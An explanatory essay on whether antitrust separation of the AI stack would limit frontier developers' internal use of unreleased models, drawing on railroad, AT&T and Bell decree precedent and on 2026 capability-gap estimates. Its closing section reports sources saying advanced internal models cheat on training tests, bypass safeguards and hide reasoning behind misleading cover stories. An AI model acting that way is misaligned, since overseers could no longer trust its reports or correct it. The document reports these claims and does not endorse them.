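# Internal use of frontier AI models and the limits of structural separation

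## Structural separation and internal deployment explained

Structural separation is a rule that bars a company in one layer of an industry from owning or running a business in another. The idea comes from more than a century of American railroad, banking and telephone law. In artificial intelligence, such a rule would keep a single company from owning AI chips, cloud computing and AI models together. Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the developer's own organization. This concept is much newer and comes from researchers who worry that a developer with a strong enough private model could use it to get far ahead of competitors and governments. Whether structural separation would address that worry depends on the details of how each works.

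### The layers of the industry

The AI stack is the set of layers that make up the industry: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications that run on top. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, follow a single request down through it. Someone asks ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT is an application, and it hands the request to a model, at that time GPT-4. The model runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure needs processors, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. (The joke, they report, was not funny.)

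Very few companies control the lower layers. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that chip factories need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out servers, storage and network connections. There is more competition in models, where the leaders when Sitaraman wrote were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all with enormous resources. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best existing capability.

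A model is the product of training, a long and expensive computation that extracts patterns from data and stores them as numbers. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, calls models the "brains" behind applications. A developer can publish the numbers for anyone to download, or keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests from a customer's software and returns answers. API customers never hold the model, so the developer controls who can use it and can exclude everyone outside the company.

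Some firms operate in several layers at once. Google, for instance, rents out cloud computing and trains frontier models. Sitaraman worries that a cloud company with its own models could favor them over those of competitors that depend on its servers.

### Separation and its aims

American lawmakers have faced that kind of conflict before, and several times they responded by splitting the businesses apart. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) reviews these cases. Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse: that a company is too big, and that it combines businesses that should be separate. Structural separation addresses the combination. A strict version bars the company from the second business altogether, while a milder one lets it stay in that business only through a separate affiliate.

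Coal is the classic example. By 1900 six firms owned 90 percent of the country's anthracite, and the railroads that had captured this market also ran the tracks on which independent mines depended. The independents found that the railroads would not supply enough cars to carry their coal. Congress had already outlawed discrimination by railroads. In the Hepburn Act of 1906 it went further, with a "commodities clause" that forbade a railroad to carry goods which it had itself mined or made, or in which it held an interest. (Timber was exempt, because some railroads existed only to haul lumber.)

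The Supreme Court at first let railroads hold shares in a coal company as long as the two were truly distinct. Over the following decade it grew stricter. In a 1915 case, the railroad's vice president was also the coal company's president, and the firms shared directors and an office building. The Court concluded that they were not dealing at arm's length. By 1920 the justices had also noticed that a railroad could use exclusive contracts to get much of what the law forbade it to get through ownership.

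In the 1970s AT&T provided local and long-distance telephone service, owned the equipment maker Western Electric and ran the research center Bell Labs. Rival long-distance carriers could reach customers only through the local exchanges, which AT&T controlled, and the government sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T had illegally refused to connect them. The two sides announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. AT&T spun off its 22 local operating companies into seven regional ones under the settlement on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture*. The Justice Department reasoned that a ban on discrimination would not be enough while AT&T still had a motive to discriminate. Even so, the settlement also required the newly independent local companies to give every long-distance carrier access of equal type, quality and price.

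The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001), a non-binding text from an organization of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes rules that remove a company's incentive to shut rivals out from rules that limit its ability to do so. A company that controls an input its rivals need can offer them worse quality or terms, limit capacity to leave no room for newcomers, or use legal procedure to delay access. Separation removes the incentive to do any of this. A non-discrimination duty, which requires a supplier to serve all comparable customers on the same terms, forbids the conduct but leaves the incentive in place.

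Narechania and Sitaraman think the duty alone is second-best to separation, because regulators must watch how a company behaves, whereas anyone can check whether it owns a forbidden business. But they also think separation may need to be combined with the duty, since an independent cloud company could still refuse some customers or charge them prohibitive prices. The OECD asks governments to weigh separation against the efficiencies that a combined company may offer.

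Khan finds six aims that recur across the American cases. One aim in most of them was to end conflicts of interest, and with them a company's favoritism towards its own units. Regulators also wanted to stop companies from using protected profits in one market to fund the takeover of another, to keep vital services stable, to widen the range of producers, and to have a rule simple enough to enforce. The sixth aim, preventing excessive concentration of economic and political power, is closest to the present fear about private AI models, though the lawmakers who pressed it hardest were concerned about banks.

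### Models that stay inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization." Release, or external deployment, means making it available to customers or the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but also separates internal deployment from development. A tool that engineers are still building is in development, and internal deployment starts once it does useful work. A model can be deployed internally for months before it is released, as GPT-4 was, or never be released.

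A "system" includes the trained model, the instructions it operates under, and the databases it can access. The same model can therefore be used in two quite different systems, one for customers and one for staff.

The most obvious difference between internal and released models is their safeguards. Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests, and add filters and usage limits. For research, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including dangerous ones. Safeguards tend to reduce capability somewhat, and a company risks less damage to its reputation from a tool that customers never see. Stix and colleagues therefore expect pressure to weaken safeguards on internal models.

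A model that does research for the developer may also need permissions that a customer's chatbot lacks, such as running code on the developer's own servers. Kwon and Casper write that it might receive read access to the company's code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Stix and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model could have permission to alter its own weights (the numbers that training produced) or the tools staff use to oversee it.

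It is harder to know how much of this happens at any particular company. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative, and in April 2025 they found no public evidence about the permissions that internal systems have. The use of helpful-only models is better supported, since both papers treat it as ordinary industry practice.

Most chat models work under a system prompt, a text placed before each user's request that sets how the model should behave. Customers normally can't change the developer's prompt. Employees may be able to, and an employee could, for example, tell the model always to favor that employee's interests. Stix and colleagues cite a mild case involving Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its prompt at one point told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Journalists reported the instruction, and an xAI engineer seemingly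 confirmed it. But Grok 3 had been released to the public, so outsiders could examine it.

A developer can give internal access to its whole staff, to particular teams, or to a handful of executives. Limiting access to a smaller group reduces the number of people who can leak or steal the model. It also reduces the number who know what the model can do and what it is doing, and confidentiality agreements may bind all of them.

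Outsiders learn about a released model from customers' reactions, academic tests, press reports and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper observe that an internally deployed model produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Such a model is also less clearly defined. Customers want stable versions with names and dates, while engineers can retrain an internal system, connect it to others and split off variants without a set point for assessment.

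### From private use to decisive advantage

A private model that only saved a company's engineers some time would matter little outside the company. The larger fear is that it could give the company a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to override rivals and public institutions. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues define the related term "decisive strategic advantage" more strictly, as enough superiority for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. A company could fall well short of that and still be able to defy the government of the country it operates in.

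A high market share is different from decisive advantage. Competition authorities worry about what the OECD calls "substantial and enduring market power," which lets a firm set terms for its customers and suppliers but leaves it subject to the law. AT&T had market power over American telephony for decades, yet the Justice Department made it give up its local companies in a settlement that a single district judge supervised for twelve years. If AT&T had held a decisive advantage, it could have ignored that judge. A developer that sells nothing has no market share, but it might still, in principle, have a model that nobody could resist.

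The argument that leads from private use to that position has five steps:

1. A frontier developer trains a model that is better than anything its rivals have.
2. It keeps the model to itself, permanently or for long enough to matter.
3. It puts the model to work on AI research. This is research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. If the result is a better model that speeds up the work further, the developer has a research feedback loop.
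4. It pulls ahead. Rivals without such a model still work at the old pace, and the capability gap, the difference in ability between their models and the developer's, widens.
5. It turns the lead into power, whether through weapons, cyberattacks, economic dominance or political influence.

Stix and colleagues describe a version of the whole sequence and give a motive for the second step. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, which is the scarcest and most expensive work in the company, keeping the model may be worth more than selling it, partly because rivals then can't use it. The last two steps are the core of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Its adherents hold that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up, and that the leader could then build weapons that neutralize every opponent's defenses at little cost. They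 often picture the leader as a state, so a company would have to overcome its own government as well as its competitors.

Other people reject the conclusion outright. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over much human work and make it faster and cheaper, but leave the basic order of states and economies intact. People who hold this view can accept that companies keep strong models private, and even that research speeds up, but still deny that either lets one actor prevail over all the others.

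Each step can fail, and each needs to be tested against its own evidence. A rival may train an equal model a month later. Keeping a model off the market means giving up revenue that could help pay for the next training run. Research may have to wait for computing time, however capable the model is. Ideas leak, and competitors copy them. A large lead in AI may not bring control over an army or a court.

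A long chain of steps is also less likely than it seems when told as a story. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier steps have held. All five then hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The 80 percent is only illustrative, and the true figures surely differ between steps. A break in the chain would not make the earlier steps harmless, because a developer that completed only the first four would still have abilities that no regulator had examined.

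The first and third steps in the list require large numbers of chips and data centers, but owning them is not one of the steps. A developer that does not own them has to get them from someone else.

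## Which dealings separation rules cover, and where internal use falls

Several groups want to separate the layers of the AI stack, though they disagree about where to divide them. Nearly all of their proposals regulate dealings between businesses. These proposals would not restrict a developer that owns neither a chip company nor a cloud, trains a model on rented computers, and gives the model only to its own researchers, because that developer builds and uses the model within a single business.

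### The proposals

Narechania and Sitaraman would mainly separate cloud computing from the layers above it. A cloud company would sell computing for any use, much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no models or applications of its own to favor. They would let chips and clouds, the two lower layers, stay under one owner if regulators decide they work better that way, but that owner still couldn't own models or applications.

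In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali writes that separation would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to give up their cloud businesses, which together take nearly two-thirds of the industry's revenue. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, adds that shareholders might even gain, since some investors think the cloud businesses would be worth more on their own.

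The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* has the longest list of possible separations. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They could also make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keep model companies out of other AI markets, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, or bar "Big Tech" from owning data centers and energy companies.

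The worry behind all of this, which Stucke and Ezrachi describe in general terms in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, is that a few firms come to dominate one layer and then extend their power into the next. The table applies four of the tools to the developer that rents its computers.

| Tool | What triggers it | What it changes | Effect on the developer's private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban or divestiture | One company owns both a cloud and a model business | The two get separate owners | None; the developer already complies |
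| Ban on cross-investment | A chip or cloud company buys a stake in a developer | The developer needs other investors | None on its use; possibly less money for computing |
| Non-discrimination duty | A supplier treats one customer worse than another, or worse than its own units | Terms and prices become equal | None, unless the developer's own researchers count as customers |
| Limit on lines of business | A developer enters another market | The developer must leave that market | None on research; fewer ways to profit from the model |

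### Owners and investors

Divestiture would prevent Google from owning both Google Cloud and the Gemini models. Whichever company kept the models would have to rent computers from an independent supplier, but its researchers could still use an unreleased Gemini every day.

For companies that do own a cloud, whether a separation rule covers internal use depends on its wording. The AI Now Institute speaks of keeping them out of "the market for AI foundation models." A cloud company that trained a model and never sold it could argue that it was not in that market. Such a law would give the company a reason to keep its model private, since it could legally use the model but not sell it. Ramzanali would forbid the same company to operate both the infrastructure and the models that depend on it, which does cover a private model.

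A developer might also build data centers only for its own use. That probably wouldn't make it a cloud company, because the cloud that Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate is a platform with outside customers. In railroad law, the commodities clause of 1906 similarly exempted goods that a railroad needed for its own operations. AI Now's suggestion about data centers would cover these facilities, but perhaps only if they belong to companies already known as Big Tech.

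Bans on cross-investment address a newer problem, which is that a company has a reason to favor businesses in which it owns shares. According to Ramzanali, at the start of 2026 Microsoft was one of the largest investors in OpenAI, all three cloud giants had significant stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia was becoming a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI was buying into AMD, Nvidia's competitor. A ProMarket analysis of Nvidia's investments raises the possibility that Nvidia could charge more to companies in which it has no stake.

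A ban would remove that motive and force developers to raise money elsewhere, which might slow any that could not raise enough. It could also reduce oversight, since a large investor may be one of the few outsiders with a right to ask what the company has built.

### Duties to customers

In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's Claude models, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was about to buy. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want to outlaw such cutoffs. (Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, which regulates American telecommunications.) Under their proposal, a model provider could not drop a customer for competing with it, slow rival applications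 while speeding up its own, or use customers' data to copy their products.

Windsurf had a grievance because it had been buying Claude. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own staff from the start, it would not have had a customer to cut off, or any terms of sale to compare.

One way around this limit is the duty, as Narechania and Sitaraman describe it, to treat outside businesses and a company's own business lines neutrally. If a developer's coding product uses a model that outside coding companies can't buy, the developer is favoring itself, and a regulator could tell it to sell the model or stop using it in the product. A bolder regulator could treat the research department as another business line. The duty would then become a parity rule that lets outsiders buy whatever the company's researchers use, on the same terms.

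Parity would end exclusive internal use by forcing release, so it is both the most powerful antimonopoly tool for this purpose and the most dangerous. The company would have to sell the unfinished and helpful-only models its researchers use to the public, or take them away from the staff who test them. Parity would therefore need an exemption for testing, which would give developers an incentive to describe research as testing. Ramzanali and Wheeler do not propose parity of this kind, because they are concerned with companies that build applications.

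Even the ordinary duty is some way from being law. Europe's Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favoring their own services, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission decided against extending it to generative AI. In the United States, courts struck down an attempt to apply telecommunications neutrality rules to broadband.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that competitors might have to use federated learning, a method in which many participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Every participant would then benefit from improvements from the others' applications. This would affect model training more than the other rules do, but the improvements would come from applications that customers use, which a private research model doesn't have.

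### Cuts inside the model layer

Two variants come closer to covering internal use. One is AI Now's proposal to keep model developers out of other markets related to AI. It would force Anthropic to give up Claude Code, its coding product, and would end OpenAI's purchases of application companies. A developer could still work on its next model, because that work is not a separate market.

The best-documented precedent suggests that such a limit can still influence research. A 1956 consent decree, a court order to which both sides agreed, confined AT&T to telecommunications. The decree, reprinted in full in Iardella's *Western Electric and the Bell System* (1964), expressly allowed experiments to develop new communications services. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that AT&T's research afterwards shifted towards telecommunications,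 the only business still open to it. The same logic is somewhat worrying for AI, because a company that may only sell models has even more reason to devote its research to better models. The limit would be more useful later, because it would close off some of the industries in which a developer could turn a lead into wealth.

The other variant would split research from commercial use within the model layer. AI Now does not list it, and its effect depends on which company holds the model. If a research company trained models and licensed them to a separate sales company, the research company would still have its newest model to itself. Outsiders would also find the research company harder to observe, because it would have only one customer.

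A stricter split would give researchers a model only once it was on sale, and on the same terms as everyone else. The FCC designed something similar for AT&T in 1980. AT&T could sell telephones and computer-based services only through a "fully separated subsidiary." *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1981) lists the conditions. The subsidiary had to have its own officers, staff and software. It could not own transmission lines, its computer-based services could not share computers with AT&T's telephone carriers, and it got access to the network on the same terms as any competitor.

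A research subsidiary on these lines could not use a model to build the next one until customers had the model too, which would interrupt the research feedback loop at its most direct point. But the people who train a model are themselves AI researchers and have to use it to find out what it can do, whereas AT&T could hand over telephone sales without disturbing its network. The law would therefore need a boundary between testing and useful work, roughly where Kwon and Casper put the start of internal deployment. This would in effect be a rule about internal use, and someone would have to check compliance inside the company, so it would lose the ease of enforcement that Narechania and Sitaraman value in separation.

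Licensing is an antimonopoly tool that can apply even when a company has no second business. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania discuss licenses to enter an industry, like those for airlines and nuclear plants, and suggest that they could ensure that certain foundation models are effective and do not endanger health or safety. A license required to train a model, and not just to sell one, would cover models that companies keep private. However, this is safety regulation, and it works the same way regardless of who owns the cloud.

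### Growth without a violation

Separation would need new legislation. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization, but for the most part it doesn't cover a company that overwhelms its rivals with secret technology. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp* (1966), the Supreme Court defined the offense as having monopoly power in a relevant market and having acquired or kept that power willfully, as distinct from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident."

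Grinnell, a maker of plumbing supplies and fire sprinklers, bought control of the three largest companies in central-station protection, which monitors alarms remotely. Buying up an industry is very different from building something better than everyone else in it.

The government would have trouble proving either part of the test against the developer of a private model. Courts usually look for monopoly power in sales, and a private model has no sales. The developer might have a monopoly in something it does sell, such as an older model or an application. But if it won that position because the private model improved its products, it grew by offering a superior product, and the law deliberately allows such growth so that success alone does not make a laboratory suspect.

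The law can still reach exclusionary conduct around the model, such as a contract that forbids a cloud company to serve other developers. Large companies have recently tried to defend such restrictions as mere refusals to help a competitor. *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025) reports that this argument failed for Apple, Google, Live Nation and the property-data company CoStar. In CoStar's case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that limiting other people's dealings with a rival is different from declining to deal with the rival oneself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Fights Loom as Companies Seek to Protect Platforms*.

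### Refusing to sell a model

The remaining situation is a simple refusal, in which a rival wants to buy access to the private model and the developer says no. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon, a local telephone company, had a statutory duty to share its network with competitors, and regulators had penalized it for sharing it poorly. The Court declined to add antitrust liability. It thought that judges would struggle with a large number of technical complaints, and that mistaken verdicts would discourage the competition that the law is meant to protect.

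Plaintiffs had relied on the *Aspen Skiing* case of 1985, in which a ski company ended a voluntary agreement with a smaller competitor and would not sell to it even at the retail price. Turning down profitable sales suggested that the company was accepting a short-term loss to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance to do so was little evidence of a similar motive.

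A developer that has never offered its best model to anyone is in much the same position. The case against a developer is stronger if it used to sell each new model and then stopped. JD Supra's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* describes a dispute over a cloud company's interconnection services. The court accepted that cutting off a rival's existing access was enough to allege a refusal to deal, though it dismissed the claim on other grounds. A rival who had bought earlier models could point to a similar history, and to the revenue the developer gave up when it stopped selling.

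The developer would have a good reply, which is that the model earns more by doing research than it would by serving customers. Stix and colleagues expect developers to have this motive, and if the claim is true, the developer has sacrificed no profit. The rival would also have to convince a judge that years of buying old models amounted to a course of dealing in the new one.

The other possible route is the essential-facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may break the law by denying rivals an input they can't do without. A recent Ninth Circuit case resembles withholding a model fairly closely. Apple had replaced a heart-rate algorithm and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data with another company, which sued. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims* explains that the court treated this as a refusal to deal and started from the rule that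 companies have no general duty to deal. The Network Law Review finds two exceptions in the opinion, one for ending a profitable relationship and one for essential facilities. The plaintiff qualified for neither. As long as several developers have comparable models, it is hard to see how any one model could be essential. One developer might eventually get far enough ahead to make the argument convincing, but a lawsuit filed then would probably be too slow to matter.

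Some lawyers think courts have read *Trinko* too broadly. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, cites three appeals court decisions since 2020, including one in which the judges rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. Speaking for the Justice Department in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades compared *Trinko* to the Wizard of Oz, much less imposing once someone pulls back the curtain, but he also accepted that even monopolists have no general duty to help competitors. This narrower reading of *Trinko* would help a company like Windsurf, which lost something it had been buying, much more than someone who wants a model that was never on sale.

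### The Bell decree of 1956

One antitrust case did open up the results of a company's private research. In 1949 the government sued the Bell System, which was made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, including Western Electric and Bell Labs. Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, and its inventions included the transistor and the solar cell. The government alleged that Bell had shut competitors out of the telephone equipment market, partly by signing exclusive supply contracts and refusing to license patents.

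The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. Watzinger and colleagues report that the Defense Department, which depended on Bell's research, lobbied to keep the Bell System intact. The case paused during the Korean War. Later the attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury," and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. The two sides settled in January 1956, before any testimony and with no finding that Bell had broken the law.

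AT&T kept both Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return, it had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents at reasonable royalties. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell, got less generous terms. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all U.S. patents in force.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Bell's patents were cited more often starting in 1955, soon after AT&T had proposed the licensing, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over five years, citations from other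 companies rose by 17 percent, with a rise of 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but the close match before 1955 makes the comparison fairly convincing.

The licenses had no measurable effect in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. In the version they published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside that sector. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's patents and still have nobody to sell to.

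So the decree reached in-house research through compulsory access but left in place the structure that the government had wanted to break up. The ban on other industries may also have contributed, because it assured a company using a Bell patent in, say, computers that Bell would not compete with it. The study can't fully separate the effect of that assurance from the effect of free licenses.

### An equivalent for models

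Bell's patents were public before 1956, so anyone could read them, but small companies lacked permission to use them. Developers keep model weights and training methods secret, so permission alone would be useless. The nearest precedent for requiring disclosure is in a less famous part of the decree, which Iardella also reprints. Bell had to give its American licensees manufacturing drawings and specifications for the equipment that Western Electric, itself part of Bell, made for Bell's telephone companies.

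Other decrees had similar terms. The New Jersey federal district court's 1953 decree in *United States v. General Electric Co.* has sections on blueprints and technical information for making lamps. A Department of Justice settlement required two makers of electrical resistance alloys to give would-be competitors technical help at capped prices for five years. Compelling companies to disclose industrial secrets would therefore not be new in American law.

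Weights would be easy to hand over, but sharing them would have larger consequences than sharing patents. A company that licensed a transistor patent still had to learn how to make transistors, while one that received a frontier model's weights could use the model, including any dangerous abilities, as soon as it had enough computers. The Bell decree withheld technical information from foreign-controlled companies and let government agencies restrict it for national security. A rule for weights would need at least that much protection, and some assurance that recipients could prevent theft. Access through an API would be safer, but it would have to include the models that researchers use, so it would again need the parity rule.

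Methods are harder to transfer because much of what engineers know is unwritten. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the growth of the semiconductor industry both to Bell's liberal licensing and to people who left Bell Labs, such as William Shockley, who started a transistor company in Palo Alto. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a limited transfer of methods, in which competitors might have to share their techniques for removing personal information and duplicates from training data.

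Congress would probably have to create the duty. Bell agreed to its decree to settle charges of exclusion, and a developer that had only used its own model would face no such charges. Lawmakers would also have to consider how the duty would affect investment. Bell's own follow-on research declined a little after 1956, and Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was small because regulators set Bell's profits, which limited its loss. Frontier developers have no such protection. If they had to share every model they used, some would spend less on training or hide their models.

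Separation might still be useful here. The failure in telecommunications suggests that a license does little for a company that can't reach the market. Similarly, a rival with a copy of someone's model still needs computers to run it, and an independent cloud company would have less reason to turn that rival away.

Timing may be the hardest part of the Bell case to copy. The case took seven years from complaint to decree, and the patents it freed still had an average of seven and a half years to run. A model loses its advantage much sooner, so the value of compelled access would depend on how far a developer's private models are ahead of those already on sale.

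## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

There are two ways to measure an unreleased model's lead over released ones. The release lag is the calendar time between a model's first wide use inside its developer and its release. Within one company, the capability gap is the difference in ability between its best internal model and the best one its customers can use on the same day. A long lag doesn't imply a large gap, since a developer could wait a year to release a model that barely improves on its last product.

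OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it in March 2023, and spent much of that time on testing and safety training. ChatGPT launched in the middle of this period on the older GPT-3.5, so millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. The head start probably did little for OpenAI's research, because GPT-4 could write short programs but could not carry out a research project. The models that companies held back in 2026 were much more capable.

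### Withheld models in 2026

Anthropic's staff got the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months later. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but did not make it generally available, citing its skill at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In the system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

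In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined results from several hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI also distinguished an early internal snapshot of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Because the model kept improving while it was still internal, the lag is a little hard to define.

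On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. Part of the gap remained after the release for any task that Fable 5's safeguards block.

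Governments can also lengthen the lag. The United States put export controls on Fable, and the public temporarily lost access to it. The US government also restricted the release of GPT-5.6. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that the export controls may have delayed Fable's internal use as well, but not its development.

On September 5, just after GPT-6 Astra went on general sale, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders couldn't get it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post. Sottiaux added that OpenAI would launch some products at its next developer conference instead of in mid-2027 because productivity had risen so much. An executive has reasons to praise a new product, and the post gives neither measurements nor the date when staff got Astra.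 It is still unusually direct testimony about the value of exclusive access.

On September 8, only a few days after customers got access to Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra." Liberty cautions that Astra may not have helped build this model, because the timing may not line up. Either way, competitors have a problem, because the developer may already be using the next generation by the time they can buy the current one.

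A mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, later proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills (2026) adds in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems.

The proofs are good evidence that a gap exists but poor evidence of its size. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran on the order of 10,000 agents (copies of the model that each work on a task independently) at once. Few customers could pay for that, and it is unclear how far a released model would have got with the same resources. Some of the advantage comes from computing power, which OpenAI would still have if it released the model.

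### The gap at Anthropic

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) plots released and unreleased Anthropic models on one chart, giving the unreleased ones labels such as "Model 4".

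The chart's vertical scale is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, is item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form each model has a capability *c*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

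1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the points. A computer can find the values of *c*, *d* and *a* that best fit all the known scores, even if no model has been tested on every benchmark.

The effect of an index point on a benchmark score therefore depends on how hard the benchmark is for the model, so index points can't be read as percentage points. If *a* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a five-point advantage would raise the expected score from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model's level. On a benchmark where the weaker model scores 98 percent, the same advantage would add about one percentage point.

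On Epoch AI's public version of the index, five points is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, which scores about 143, and its o3 of April 2025, which scores about 147. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. However, Anthropic's version also uses internal benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

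Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026) used METR's chart to estimate the gap. It compared the internal models with those the public could use on each day from late February, when the early Mythos Preview appeared, to late September, when Model 4 appeared. The average gap was about 5 points. It was 5.4 after accounting for the period without Fable, and 4.5 under another assumption.

The average lead depends heavily on the dates used. METR's chart places each internal model at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them." The people who trained a model had it earlier, and perhaps a few other teams did too, so the best model that anyone at Anthropic could use was at times further ahead than the average suggests. But the period covered begins just as a much stronger model arrives, and starting it some months earlier would probably give a smaller average.

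The gap also varied. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Each pair may be different snapshots of the same underlying model. dprkay converts that difference into three weeks of progress, based on the chart's recent trend of about 29 points a year.

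By the same conversion, Brinton's five points equal about two months. At the public index's pace of 14 points a year, five points would take more than four months. Both figures are rough, since the first relies on a trend that may not last and the second borrows a rate from a different scale. dprkay also warns that the error bars on the scores are very large. A lead of a few months at one company is a fair reading of the evidence, but the chart is too imprecise for a much more exact estimate.

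### The debate over keeping models inside

The gap could become much larger if companies stopped releasing their best models. On November 24 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources said both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely.

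Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards for passing tests. The sources say more capable models get better at cheating on these tests, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story."

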